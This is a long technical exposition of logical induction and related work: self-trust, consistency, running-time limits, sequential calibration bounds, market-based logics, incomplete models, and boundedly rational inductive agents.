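Let G be the sentence "P(G) < ½". If P(G) were below ½, this rule would require P to assign probability 1 to G, since G states exactly that. If P(G) were above ½, the rule would require P to assign probability 1 to G being false, so P(G) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) is exactly ½. P assigns probability 1 to P(G) being within any given positive distance of ½, however small, but only probability ½ to P(G) being below ½.

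MIRI described this as apparently the first definition of truth expressive enough for reasoning about oneself. This claim needs qualifying because P gives only approximate information about itself and assigns most sentences probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that such an assignment exists, but it doesn't show how to compute one. No program could compute one that was coherent and gave the axioms of arithmetic probability 1, for the reason given at the start. A logical inductor satisfies the rule only approximately, with errors that shrink over time, but a program can compute its prices for each day.

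### Expected values

To describe what an inductor expects its prices to be later, we need an average over possible values. Garrabrant and colleagues define a *logically uncertain variable* as a formula that provably picks out exactly one number. Examples are the output of a certain program, or the number that is 1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 otherwise. For a variable X between 0 and 1, the expected value on day n is

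E_n(X) = [P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/n") + … + P_n("X > (n−1)/n")] ÷ n.

Suppose that on day 10 the market gives equal probability to X being 0.9 and 0.3. "X > 0", "X > 0.1" and "X > 0.2" cost $1 each. The six claims from "X > 0.3" to "X > 0.8" are true only if X is 0.9, so they cost 50 cents each, and "X > 0.9" costs nothing. The ten prices add up to $6, so E_10(X) is 0.6, the average of 0.9 and 0.3.

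The definition above always gives an expected value between 0 and 1. A more obvious definition, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and weights each by its probability, could give a value above 1. For example, an inductor that hasn't yet learned that X has only one value might price "X is between 0.8 and 0.9" and "X is between 0.9 and 1" at 90 cents each. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that using n thresholds on day n is a fairly arbitrary choice.

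These expected values behave much like those in ordinary probability theory. They converge, and the expected value of a sum approaches the sum of the expected values. The variable 1(φ_n), which is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false, has an expected value that approaches the price of φ_n.

### Today's price and tomorrow's

Suppose the market assigns equal probability to tomorrow's price of φ being 90 cents or 30 cents. Today's price should then be about 60 cents. If it is 70 cents instead, a trader can sell a share of φ for 70 cents and buy a tenth of a share in each of the ten claims above for a total of 60 cents. This bundle is worth exactly X, where X is tomorrow's price of φ in dollars. The trader then reverses both trades the next day.

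| | Tomorrow's price is 90 cents | Tomorrow's price is 30 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Sells φ today | +70 cents | +70 cents |
| Buys the bundle today | −60 cents | −60 cents |
| Buys φ back tomorrow | −90 cents | −30 cents |
| Sells the bundle tomorrow | +90 cents | +30 cents |
| Total | +10 cents | +10 cents |

Introspection lets the trader sell the bundle for the right amount. Tomorrow, X will be a current price, and the market prices claims about its current prices almost correctly. If such opportunities kept coming, the trader would make 10 cents from each and exploit the market.

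The general theorem, *no expected net update*, allows a longer wait than one day. Let f be a function like the one used for feedback in the section on calibration, so that f(n) is a day later than n and a program can compute it in time polynomial in f(n). For any efficiently computable sequence φ_n, the difference between

P_n(φ_n) and E_n("P_{f(n)}(φ_n)")

converges to zero. If f(n) is 2ⁿ, for example, the price on day 30 should be close to the price the market expects on about day one billion. A similar theorem, *expected future expectations*, replaces the sentences with variables X_n, so that E_n(X_n) approaches E_n("E_{f(n)}(X_n)"). Once an inductor has learned how expected values work, it no longer prices something low while expecting to price it high later.

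### Trusting one's later self

A reasoner's current price for a sentence can equal its expected future price even if it has no confidence in its later beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner that prices φ at 50 cents and expects to find out later whether φ is true, but expects to respond by pricing φ at $0 if it is true and $1 if it is false. The average of the later prices is 50 cents, the same as today's, even though the reasoner expects its later belief about φ to be completely wrong.

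Trust requires something closer to

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

One possible condition on a reasoner is that if it learned that it would later give a sentence φ a probability above p, it would give φ a probability of at least p now. The reflection principle is very similar, but concerns an exact later probability. No sensible reasoner satisfies this condition for every sentence. For example, let φ be "my probability for this sentence on day f(n) is below 0.5". If the reasoner learned that this later probability would be above 0.5, φ would certainly be false, so the reasoner should give it probability 0 now, but the condition requires at least 0.5.

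In this case, the earlier reasoner knows better than the later one because it has been told exactly which side of 50 cents the later price is on. The *self-trust* theorem takes away this advantage by making the threshold fuzzy. Let Ind_δ(x > p) be 0 if x is at most p, 1 if x is above p + δ, and (x − p)/δ in between. Then for any efficiently computable φ_n and positive fractions δ_n, and any thresholds p_n between 0 and 1 that an efficient program can write out as continuous formulas in the prices,

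E_n("1(φ_n) × Ind_{δ_n}(P_{f(n)}(φ_n) > p_n)") ≳ p_n × E_n("Ind_{δ_n}(P_{f(n)}(φ_n) > p_n)").

The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero as n grows. The right side is p_n times the current probability that the inductor will later give φ_n a probability above p_n, with borderline cases counting in part. The left side is the current probability that this happens and φ_n is true. So among the cases where this happens, the inductor now expects φ_n to be true at least a fraction p_n of the time.

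In the example with 90 and 30 cents, if the threshold is 80 cents and δ is 5 cents, the expected value of the indicator is 0.5, so "φ is true and tomorrow's price is 90 cents" must cost at least about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 cents. The reasoner who expects to react insanely fails this test because it gives a 50% probability to a later price of $1, but no probability to φ being true in that case.

Self-trust follows from a more general theorem about multiplying a variable by a weight w that depends continuously on the later prices. On day f(n) those prices are known, so w is a known number, and the market's expected value for w × X_n is nearly w times its expected value for X_n. Since the two will nearly agree on day f(n), a trader can profit from any lasting difference between them on day n, as in the table. The fuzzy threshold is a weight of this kind, but a sharp threshold is not, because it isn't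 continuous.

Using the later price as the weight shows that the inductor expects its later beliefs to be more accurate than its current ones. In the example, φ should be true 90% of the time when tomorrow's price is 90 cents and 30% of the time when it is 30 cents. Tomorrow's price then has an expected squared error of 0.09 in the first case and 0.21 in the second, or 0.15 on average, compared with 0.24 for today's price of 60 cents.

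The probability that the inductor should assign to the self-referential sentence depends on how precisely the later price is specified. It should be very low if the price is specified as exactly 50 cents, but about 50% if the price is specified only as extremely close to 50 cents.

The reflection principle is stronger than the theorems about logical inductors because it applies to an exact later price, to every sentence, and on every day. The theorems only describe long-run behavior on sequences that an efficient program can write out. On any particular day, an inductor may expect its later price for a particular sentence to be badly wrong. No theorem of this kind could rule this out, because an inductor remains a logical inductor when its prices are changed on finitely many days.

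The drug that makes people confident they can fly isn't a counterexample to self-trust in this form, because the later prices in the theorem are the output of a fixed program, and that output doesn't change if someone damages the computer. An inductor that assigned a significant probability to tampering could still defer to the program's output without deferring to the numbers on the screen.

### Trusting the axioms

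For formal proof, the natural version of self-trust is a theory that proves "if this theory proves φ, then φ is true" for every sentence φ. When φ is "0 = 1", the theory also proves that φ is false, so it proves that it never proves φ. It therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list can do this only if it is inconsistent. Logical inductors avoid the problem by replacing proof with high probability.

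They also come to trust the axioms, in a limited sense. Let Con(m) be the claim that no proof of a contradiction from the axioms has m or fewer symbols. If the axioms are consistent, then for any computable function f,

P_n("Con(f(n))") converges to 1.

The function f can grow as fast as one likes. With the Ackermann function, the claim for day 10 covers every proof of up to Ack(10, 10) symbols, more than anyone could check. Each claim is still a theorem, since a finite search would in principle settle it, and it is short because f(n) can be written without being calculated. By provability induction, the inductor's probabilities for these claims therefore approach 1. An inductor for Peano arithmetic also comes to trust stronger theories such as ZFC in this way, provided that they are consistent.

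Classifying consistent theories as consistent is unimpressive alone, since a program could assume that every theory is consistent until it found a contradiction. But that program would misclassify some inconsistent theories for a very long time. If an efficient program writes out a sequence of inconsistent theories, the inductor's price for "the nth theory is inconsistent" on day n approaches $1, even if the shortest contradictions are too long for anyone to have found by then. The inductor may still be unable to pick out the inconsistent theories from a mixture that no efficient method can separate.

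The claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent covers proofs of every length at once, and by non-dogmatism its limit price is below $1.

The halting problem has the same pattern. Turing proved that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. Suppose an efficient program writes out a sequence of programs that never stop. For any computable f, the price on day n of "the nth program stops within f(n) steps" approaches zero. But if the axioms can't prove that a particular program never stops, the limit price of "it stops eventually" is above zero. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, assuming there is none.

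None of this violates Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which concerns what the axioms prove. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the theorem rules out a proof from its axioms that Con(m) holds for every m. But the axioms do prove Con(m) for each particular m, so the inductor can become certain of each one. One can also build an inductor for Peano arithmetic whose limit price for the general claim is 99 cents, even though the axioms don't prove it.

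## Running time and speed of convergence

Almost every guarantee so far is about long-run prices. But people consult a logical inductor on a particular day, and the logical induction criterion implies nothing about that day's prices, because changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor.

To prove this, Garrabrant and colleagues take a trader that exploits one market and turn it into a trader that exploits another market whose prices differ on only finitely many days. The new trader has the first market's prices for those days built in, because the original trader's formulas may keep referring to them. Suppose the original trader buys P₁(φ) shares of some theorem every day, and the price of φ on day 1 is 30 cents in the first market but 90 cents in the second. Copied unchanged, its formula would buy three times as many shares in the second market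 every day. With the price of 0.3 built in, the new trader places the same orders as the original. The two can gain different amounts only on the days when prices differ, so their net worths never differ by more than a fixed sum. If one is bounded below but not above, so is the other.

Any guarantee about a given day therefore has to be proved for a particular algorithm, and even then there is a limit to what can be guaranteed.

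### No computable deadline

No program can take any sentence and any margin and compute a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of its limit. Suppose one could. To test a sentence φ, we could run the program with a margin of 25 cents and then compute the price of φ on the day after the one it returns. If φ is a theorem of Peano arithmetic, its limit price is $1, so the price that day must be at least 75 cents. If the axioms refute φ, its limit price is $0, so the price must be at most 25 cents. By answering "yes" above 50 cents and "no" otherwise, we could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

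Garrabrant and colleagues proved the stronger result that no program can do this even if its deadlines have to be correct only for theorems. Suppose a program could. Given a theorem φ and a margin ε, it would give a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. For any sentence φ, we could then run two searches side by side, one for a proof of φ and one for a margin ε and a day after its deadline when the price is not above 1 − ε. If φ is a theorem, the price meets every deadline and the first search succeeds. If φ isn't a theorem, non-dogmatism keeps its limit price below $1, so the second search succeeds. For example, if the limit is 99 cents, the price eventually misses the deadline for a margin of half a cent. One search always succeeds, so we could tell whether any given sentence is a theorem, which is impossible.

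For any computable function of a sentence's length, however fast it grows, some theorem's price takes longer than the function's value to get close to $1. There is also no general computable bound on the time needed to learn sequences of theorems, because a program can write out the same theorem every day, and such a bound would then apply to each individual theorem.

The first argument applies to any computable method, market-based or not, whose probabilities approach 1 for theorems and 0 for refutable sentences. It doesn't rule out deadlines for narrower classes of questions, such as claims about individual digits of pi, which a program can always settle.

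### The cost of one day's prices

Garrabrant and colleagues don't state a running time for their algorithm, because it depends heavily on the order in which the firm lists the traders and the market maker tries fractions. They call the running time "abysmal".

The market maker looks for safe prices by trying one list of prices after another. If the firm trades in only ten sentences and the market maker considers only whole numbers of cents, there are 101¹⁰ lists, or about 10²⁰. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3,500 years. Whole cents may also be too coarse, since by day 20 the firm's trades are allowed to gain at most about a ten-thousandth of a cent.

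Checking even a single list takes a lot of computation. The market maker has to calculate the firm's gain for every combination of true and false sentences, 1,024 cases for ten sentences and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. The budgeter has to find the plausible worlds among such combinations. It writes a separate expression for each plausible world into the trader's order, so the formulas that the market maker evaluates can also grow exponentially.

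A faster way of finding the fixed point would solve only part of the problem, because running the traders can also take a long time. Each trader runs in polynomial time, but the list includes traders with polynomial time limits of every degree. If one of the first 50 traders has a limit of n⁴⁰ steps, the firm may have to run it for about 10⁶⁸ steps on day 50.

A program that does less work each day might take more days to reach good prices. Garrabrant and colleagues expected some tradeoff of this kind but left open how to measure it.

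### Counting mistakes

The construction gives one kind of finite guarantee because it limits the gains of trader k with a budget of b dollars to 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

Suppose the twentieth trader on the list has a budget of $1 and watches a series of theorems. Whenever a share in one costs 90 cents or less, the trader buys it and earns at least 10 cents once the deductive process publishes the theorem. The trader's total profit is limited to 3 × 2²¹ dollars, or about $6.3 million, so it can profit from at most about 63 million of these pricing mistakes.

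That number is so large partly because the trader never raises its stake. Suppose instead that it always spends up to 99% of its money, buying 1.1 shares for every dollar it has. Each mistake then increases its money by at least 11%, and it reaches the limit after about 150 mistakes. A logical inductor has to withstand both kinds of trader, so the smaller number applies. With a budget of $1, the limits for traders at different places on the list are roughly as follows.

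| Place on the list | Largest possible gain | Mistakes at one share each | Mistakes at 99% of its money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $6.3 million | 63 million | 150 |
| 100 | $8 × 10³⁰ | 8 × 10³¹ | 680 |
| 1,000 | $6 × 10³⁰¹ | 6 × 10³⁰² | 6,660 |

Although the last column looks almost practical, a useful trader may be much further down the list. If the firm lists traders by the length of their programs, a trader with a 1,000-bit program comes in around place 10³⁰¹ and can't start until around day 10³⁰¹, because trader k joins on day k. Putting promising traders first would require working out which ones are promising. The firm could also admit many more traders each day, but each day's prices would then take even more computation.

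Slow proofs are a worse problem, because after a trader buys a share in a theorem, the budgeter may prevent it from spending that money again until the deductive process publishes the theorem.

Suppose the shortest proof of the nth theorem in the series has 2ⁿ characters, and the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 2ⁿ. The twentieth trader spends its money on the 20th theorem on day 20 and has to wait until day 1,048,576 for the payout. If it then buys the theorem for that day, it has to wait until day 2^1,048,576, a number with more than 300,000 digits. The market could underprice a million of these theorems in the first million days, and this trader would profit from only one of them. A copy with a larger budget can hold more shares, but each extra dollar doubles the limit on its gains.

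The limit of 150 covers only the mistakes the trader can afford to bet on. It doesn't restrict how many mistakes the market makes while the trader waits, or how many days pass before the last mistake.

### When answers arrive promptly

If every question is settled before the trader's next bet, the same accounting gives a concrete bound on bias. The trader from the section on calibration multiplies its money by at least e^(0.0025n) when n chosen sentences are 10 cents too expensive on average. If that trader were twentieth on the list with a budget of $1, it would reach its limit after about 6,260 sentences, so the average overpricing can't still be 10 cents beyond that point.

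Online learning researchers study how fast such errors can shrink when the answer always comes before the next forecast. In *sequential calibration*, a forecaster announces a probability in each of T rounds against an opponent who knows her method and her past forecasts but not her latest random choice. Each probability she uses has a gap, which is the difference between the number of times the event happened and the number her forecasts implied. If it rained on 70 of the 200 days when she forecast 30%, the gap is 10. Her calibration error is the sum of these gaps.

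Foster and Vohra (1998) showed that a forecaster can keep total calibration error over T rounds from growing faster than T^(2/3). Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, describes one way to get this rate, in which the forecaster uses only m evenly spaced probabilities. Correcting the errors at all of them leaves a total error of about √(mT), and rounding adds about T/m. For a million rounds, the two terms are equal when m is 100, and each is then about 10,000, or an average of 0.01 per forecast.

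Nobody improved on the exponent 2/3 until 2025, when Dagan and colleagues lowered it by an unspecified amount. They used a game played on a row of cells. One player points to an empty cell. The other may erase any minus signs to its left and any plus signs to its right, and then writes a plus or a minus in the cell. The first player wants as many signs as possible to survive.

The cells stand for ranges of probability, and a plus means that the forecasts linked to a cell have so far been too low. If the chance of rain later drops below such a forecast, the forecaster can cancel some of the old error by using that forecast again, since it will now be too high. That is why a move further left lets the second player erase a plus. The fewer signs this player can leave on the board, the smaller the calibration error.

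*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives a better strategy for the second player and the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.6629. If we ignore constant factors, this reduces the error over a million rounds from 10,000 to about 9,500. Dagan and colleagues also showed that no forecaster can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than T^0.54389, which is about 1,800 for a million rounds, so there is still a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds.

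The upper and lower bounds now match for *smooth calibration*, where a small change in the forecasts changes the measured error only slightly. A method was already known whose error grows no faster than √T. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) constructs an opponent that forces every forecaster to make an error of that order. The opponent shifts the chance of the event in response to the forecaster's accumulated errors, which makes it harder for her to compensate for them.

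Fast convergence doesn't guarantee fast computation here either. Dagan and colleagues proved that a suitable forecaster exists but didn't give an efficient way to run it. Zhang gave an algorithm that needs on the order of T^(7/2) × log T steps for T rounds. It counts as efficient because it runs in polynomial time, but for a million rounds that is more than 10²² steps.

These bounds are far more informative than any known for logical inductors, but they apply to a much easier task, in which answers arrive promptly and predictions don't have to respect logical relations.

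### Limiting the traders

Another way to save time is to require less of the algorithm. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) works out the running time for a related criterion, which applies to an agent that makes a series of choices and receives a reward after each one. *Hypotheses* take the place of traders, and each one recommends an option and promises a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of what it promised.

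Suppose each hypothesis may use time proportional to some function g(t) in round t, such as t². Oesterheld and colleagues showed that an agent can satisfy the criterion for all these hypotheses in time proportional to g(t) × q(t), where q can be any function that grows without limit, however slowly, and can be computed quickly enough. In each round, the agent holds an auction, and the winning hypothesis chooses the option, pays what it promised and collects the reward. The agent doesn't have to search for a fixed point or check plausible worlds, because the reward settles each bet immediately.

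The extra factor q(t) is small but unavoidable. If the agent ran in time proportional to g(t), some hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, always recommend a different option, and promise the highest possible reward. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it could never show that the promise was false.

Covering every hypothesis in a class can take barely more computation than running one of them, at least when rewards come quickly. But this criterion also guarantees good behavior only in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues left open whether one could strengthen it to give the coherence of a logical inductor.

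For practical use, Garrabrant and colleagues suggested choosing a narrow subject and a set of very fast traders, then finding approximately stable prices with standard numerical methods such as gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps. They didn't test whether the resulting prices would come to follow logical patterns.

Alex Flint was more optimistic. The notice for his April 2021 talk, *Alex Flint on “A software engineer’s perspective on logical induction”*, quotes him as presenting logical induction as "a practical alternative to probability". Flint also wrote a version of the algorithm in Python. The user supplies the traders, because listing every possible program would make even a small test impractical. In his example, a single trader buys shares of "Socrates is a man" below 80 cents, and the program finds a price at which the trader stops buying. The code helps show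 how the parts of the algorithm fit together, but it still searches for prices by brute force and protects the reasoner only from traders the user supplies.

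## Versions with other logics, other goods and choices

A logical inductor's prices for φ and not-φ approach a total of $1. The criterion values shares by what they are worth in plausible worlds, and exactly one of the two sentences is true in every such world, so a share of φ and a share of not-φ are always worth $1 together. If the pair kept costing less than $1, some trader would keep buying both.

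An earlier draft of the theory got the same result from an exchange rule, which let traders give the market maker equal amounts of S and not-S for cash. Suppose S costs 50 cents and not-S costs 45. A trader can buy one share of each for 95 cents and redeem the pair for $1. Traders keep buying for the profit until the two prices add up to $1. Similar rules dealt with "and" and "or".

Abram Demski discussed this in two blog posts, the second titled *Market Logic II*. He argued that logical induction gives no reason to prefer classical logic or classical probability, because its designers had already assumed classical logic when they decided what shares pay. That seems right about the laws that hold at a single time. But prices are also calibrated and follow patterns in theorems before the proofs are found, and those results depend on the traders as well as the payoff rules.

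### Without the law of excluded middle

In classical logic, "S or not-S" is true for every sentence S (the *law of excluded middle*). Intuitionists identify mathematical truth with proof, so they accept "S or not-S" only when someone can prove S or refute it.

The Dutch book against prices that add up to less than $1 relies on this law. If nobody ever settles S, a bookie who bought both shares never collects his $1. The Dutch book against prices that add up to more than $1 still works, because the two shares together never pay more than $1. So a reasoner who doubts that every bet will pay out must still keep the total at or below $1.

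Sam Eisenstat worked out a version of logical induction that uses intuitionistic logic, in which the prices of S and not-S need not add up to $1. Demski reports that this version also breaks some other laws of probability, and that conditioning on "S or not-S" restores classical probabilities. He gives no proofs and describes Eisenstat's work as private.

A formula that a reader mentioned in a comment on *Market Logic II* helps to picture the result:

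P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).

If B is not-A, then "A and B" is a contradiction and is worthless, so the prices of A and not-A add up to the price of "A or not-A". If A costs 40 cents and not-A costs 30, "A or not-A" costs 70. Conditional on "A or not-A", A costs 40/70 of a dollar, or about 57 cents, and not-A costs about 43 cents, so the two again total $1.

### Goods that never pay out

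Demski then removed the final payoff. In his market, as in Skyrms's market for apples and oranges, a good can be anything with a price, as long as the price stays between $0 and $1. A trader's wealth is the value of its holdings at today's prices, so calculating it doesn't require considering plausible worlds.

Suppose one trader invests 70 cents in a good and another bets 30 cents that its price will fall. At a price of 70 cents, the first buys one share and the second sells one it doesn't own. The second sets aside the 70 cents it receives and its own 30, in case the price rises to $1. If the price drops to 50 cents, the first trader is 20 cents poorer and the second 20 cents richer, although nobody has found out what the good is "really" worth.

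The market doesn't need a deductive process either. A rich enough trader could hold the price of a theorem at $1 by outbidding everyone who tries to lower it. Demski therefore treats outside evidence as the influence of an arbitrarily wealthy trader.

To find the logic of such a market, he looks for exchanges that are safe at any prices. Someone with a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow after a cloudy morning can safely swap it for one that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. This corresponds to the fact that the first claim implies the second. He then defines contracts that play the part of "not", "or" and "and":

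| Contract | What the holder can redeem it for | Value if G costs 30 cents | Value if G costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not-G | $1 minus the price of G | 70 cents | $0 |
| G or not-G | whichever of the two costs more | 70 cents | $1 |
| G and not-G | whichever of the two costs less | 30 cents | $0 |
| G ⊕ not-G | the sum of their prices, up to $1 | $1 | $1 |
| G ⊕ G | twice the price of G, up to $1 | 60 cents | $1 |

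The law of excluded middle fails for "or", since "G or not-G" can be worth as little as 50 cents. It holds for the other kind of "or", written ⊕, but "G ⊕ G" can be worth more than G. Not-not-G always has the same value as G, which intuitionists don't accept in general, so this isn't Eisenstat's logic. This logic closely resembles one with degrees of truth that the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz developed in the early twentieth century.

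These contracts are unsuitable for ordinary events because they depend on prices. Suppose a share in "the coin lands heads" trades at 50 cents. "Heads and not heads" can't be true, but before the toss the holder can redeem Demski's version of that contract for a share worth 50 cents. Demski recommends the logic for ideas that nobody has yet made precise, where it is more plausible.

Most of this is a sketch. Demski didn't fully define the market or prove that traders can't exploit it. He believes that combinations of these contracts can approximate any other contract of the kind he considers, but he hadn't found a proof. The combinations would at least have to include fractions of shares, because if every good costs $0 or $1, whole contracts built in these ways are also worth $0 or $1, and none could pay a steady 50 cents. He also left open when such a market would come to treat its goods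 classically.

### Hypotheses about part of the data

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) keeps ordinary probability and uses a similar market to forecast data. The aim is to learn from hypotheses that describe only some features of the world.

Suppose bits arrive in pairs, and the second bit of each pair always copies the first. The first bits follow no rule that the forecaster knows, but 97% of them are 1s. A Bayesian considers two hypotheses:

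- The first bits are fair coin tosses, and each second bit copies the first.
- Every bit is independently 1 with probability 95%.

The first hypothesis has a log loss of about 0.69 per pair, and the second about 0.28, so the Bayesian comes to trust the second. Whenever a pair starts with 0, she then gives a 95% probability to the next bit being 1, although it is certain to be 0. The first hypothesis contained this pattern, but she no longer trusts it because it made poor guesses about the first bits.

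Kosoy's *incomplete models* separate the two. An incomplete model is a set of probability distributions that contains every weighted average of its members. The model for copying contains every distribution in which the two bits of each pair are certain to match, with no restriction on the first bits. Another model, for data with three possible values, requires only that each value always have a probability of at least 10%. This fits any process seen through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time.

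Kosoy proved that for any list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the true distribution satisfies. In the example, the forecaster's probability of a match approaches 1 for the next pair and for a pair any fixed number of places ahead. The theorem holds even if an opponent chooses the first bits after seeing the forecasts.

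The proof gives each model its own gamblers, whose bets have a positive expected profit under every distribution in the model. For the copying model, a gambler can buy shares in "the next pair will match" whenever they are cheap. It waits until its earlier bets are nearly settled before betting again, so it doesn't run out of money. The forecaster chooses probabilities at which the gamblers, each on a budget, can't make a combined profit. If the forecasts kept failing to fit the model, the gambler's profits would be unlimited.

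Each forecast is a complete probability distribution over the future, so the probabilities are coherent at every step. Kosoy proved that such a forecaster exists but did not consider how long it would take to compute or give a rate of convergence. A Bayesian who has learned a true and complete hypothesis makes forecasts that become reliable arbitrarily far ahead. Kosoy's forecaster converges in a weaker sense, because how far ahead its forecasts become reliable depends on the chosen measure of error.

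### Prices for acts that nobody takes

An agent could use a logical inductor to make decisions by comparing what it expects to get conditional on each available act. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes how this can go wrong in a very easy problem, where the agent chooses between $5 and $10 every day.

Suppose one trader starts with most of the money. It bets that the agent will get $5 for taking the $5 and nothing for taking the $10. The agent trusts the resulting prices and takes the $5. The trader was right about the $5, and its conditional bet on the $10 is cancelled because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. A trader that bets correctly on the $10 can't profit, because its bet is cancelled too. The agent can go on taking the $5 forever, and its prices will still satisfy the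 logical induction criterion.

A commenter on Garrabrant's post pointed out a repair for this example. The axioms imply that the agent gets $10 if it takes $10, so the false conditional price can't arise if the agent's prices always respect "and", "or" and "not" and give probability 1 to everything proven so far. This repair doesn't help an agent that has to learn from experience what its actions lead to.

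Another remedy is for the agent to explore by taking an act whenever the price of "I will take this act" falls below, for example, 1%. The misleading trader's bets about the $10 then sometimes count, so it loses money, and the agent eventually takes the $10 on roughly 99% of days. A reader suggested instead paying traders to keep the price of every act above 1%, but the misleading trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10.

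Exploration is risky when some acts are disastrous. It can also mislead the agent, because market prices can't reflect which days are experiments. Suppose the agent gets its $5 or $10 plus $100 times that day's price of "the agent takes $5". If it always took the $5, it would get about $105 a day. But the day's price is the same whatever the agent does, so in its experiments taking the $10 always earns $5 more. It settles on the $10 and gets little more than that. This is a form of Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already predicted the agent's choice and rewarded it accordingly. Philosophers disagree about what a rational agent would do there, but this agent would gain by committing in advance to taking the $5.

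Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even if a powerful predictor foresees every experiment. The agent sees a coin toss and then takes $5 or $10. After heads, the agent gets another $100 if the predictor, who hasn't seen the coin, expects it to take $5 after tails. Planning to take $5 after tails and $10 after heads is worth $57.50 on average, while always taking $10 is worth $10. But after tails the agent has no reason to take the $5, and after heads it can no longer choose what to do after tails. A Bayesian could choose the plan using her probabilities from before the toss. Garrabrant knew of no way to do this with a logical inductor, whose earlier beliefs don't contain a complete plan for what it might later learn.

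### Promises and tests

Oesterheld and colleagues don't use conditional prices. In round t, their agent chooses an option, expects a reward of e_t from it and receives r_t. A hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward h_t for that option. All three numbers are between 0 and 1. The agent *rejects* the hypothesis when h_t is greater than e_t, and can *test* the hypothesis only by choosing the recommended option. The hypothesis's *record* is the sum of r_t − h_t over all its tests so far.

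The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* for a class of hypotheses if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its average estimate doesn't exceed its average reward.
- For each hypothesis in the class, either the agent rejects it only finitely often, or the record falls without limit as the rejections continue.

An agent that always takes $5 and expects $5 fails the second condition. One hypothesis recommends taking the $10 and promises $10. To keep rejecting this hypothesis, the agent would have to test it, but each test pays exactly the promised $10, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero. From some round onwards, the agent must therefore expect at least $10. By the first condition, it must then actually get $10 on average, so it must take the $10 almost always.

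The same reasoning proves more generally that if some option gives a reward of at least L_t whenever the agent takes it, and an efficient program can find that option and calculate L_t, then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of L_t. This result doesn't solve Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, because taking the $5 there gives a high reward only if the market already expected the agent to take it.

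A second theorem covers payoffs that merely look random. Suppose one option pays 1 if a remote binary digit of pi is 1, and another pays a known amount x_t. A hypothesis that recommends betting on the digit and promises 0.49 earns an average of about 0.5 per test, as long as the agent can't pick out rounds where the digit is more often 0. This is more than it promised, so its record rises and the agent can't reject it forever. The agent therefore learns to bet on the digit when x_t is below ½ and to take x_t when it is above ½.

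The criterion also works in cases of self-reference. In one example, a safe option gives a reward of ½, and a risky option gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in that round and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its own choice and always took the better option would contradict itself. A boundedly rational inductive agent takes the safe option in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. A hypothesis that recommends the risky option and promises 1 gets 0 in every test, because the agent tests it by taking the risky option.

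By the usual standard of online learning, this agent has a regret of ½ in almost every round. Oesterheld and colleagues answer that low regret can be a bad goal. Suppose an agent takes option A with probability p, A gives a reward of ¼ + p/2, and B gives p/4 more than A. If the agent always takes A, it gets ¾ and has a regret of ¼, because B would have given 1. Always taking B reduces its regret to zero but also reduces its reward to ¼.

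Oesterheld and colleagues build the agent with an auction in which a hypothesis can't bid more than its wealth. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, so one that has failed can eventually bid enough to be tested again. In their simplest example, the ith hypothesis gets 1/(n × i²) in round n. If the others keep bidding 0.5, the twentieth hypothesis needs more than 10⁸⁶ rounds to save enough to match them. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²), which also meets the conditions of the proof, reduces this to about 10,000 rounds, but the agent may overestimate its rewards by more in the meantime. The researchers conjecture that one could also build such agents from logical inductors that explore at random.

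### Two such agents in a game

Suppose two of these agents play the same game in every round. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, and it guarantees at least 0.2.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that each agent's long-run average is at least what it can guarantee itself in this way. They also proved that for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than that, some pair of boundedly rational inductive agents comes arbitrarily close to it. Two agents can therefore cooperate in almost every round.

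In the proof, both agents might cooperate in 90% of rounds and always estimate a reward of 0.5. They reject the hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises a reward of 1, so they have to test it. But they use shared randomness so that whenever one tests it, the other defects too. Each test then yields a reward of 0.2 instead of 1, and the hypothesis's record falls without limit.

Results of this kind are known as *folk theorems*. In the usual folk theorems for repeated games, players cooperate because they fear later retaliation. The agents here care only about the current round, and they cooperate because of what happened in their tests.

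The criterion lets an agent choose when to test a hypothesis, and the proof relies on this. If the agent tested defection in ordinary rounds, where the other player cooperates, each test would yield a reward of 1, and the agent would have to accept the hypothesis. So the theorem shows that agents designed to coordinate their tests can cooperate, but not that two separately built agents will. Oesterheld and colleagues left open whether the frequencies of play generally converge to an equilibrium.

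## Incoherence in real prediction markets and language models

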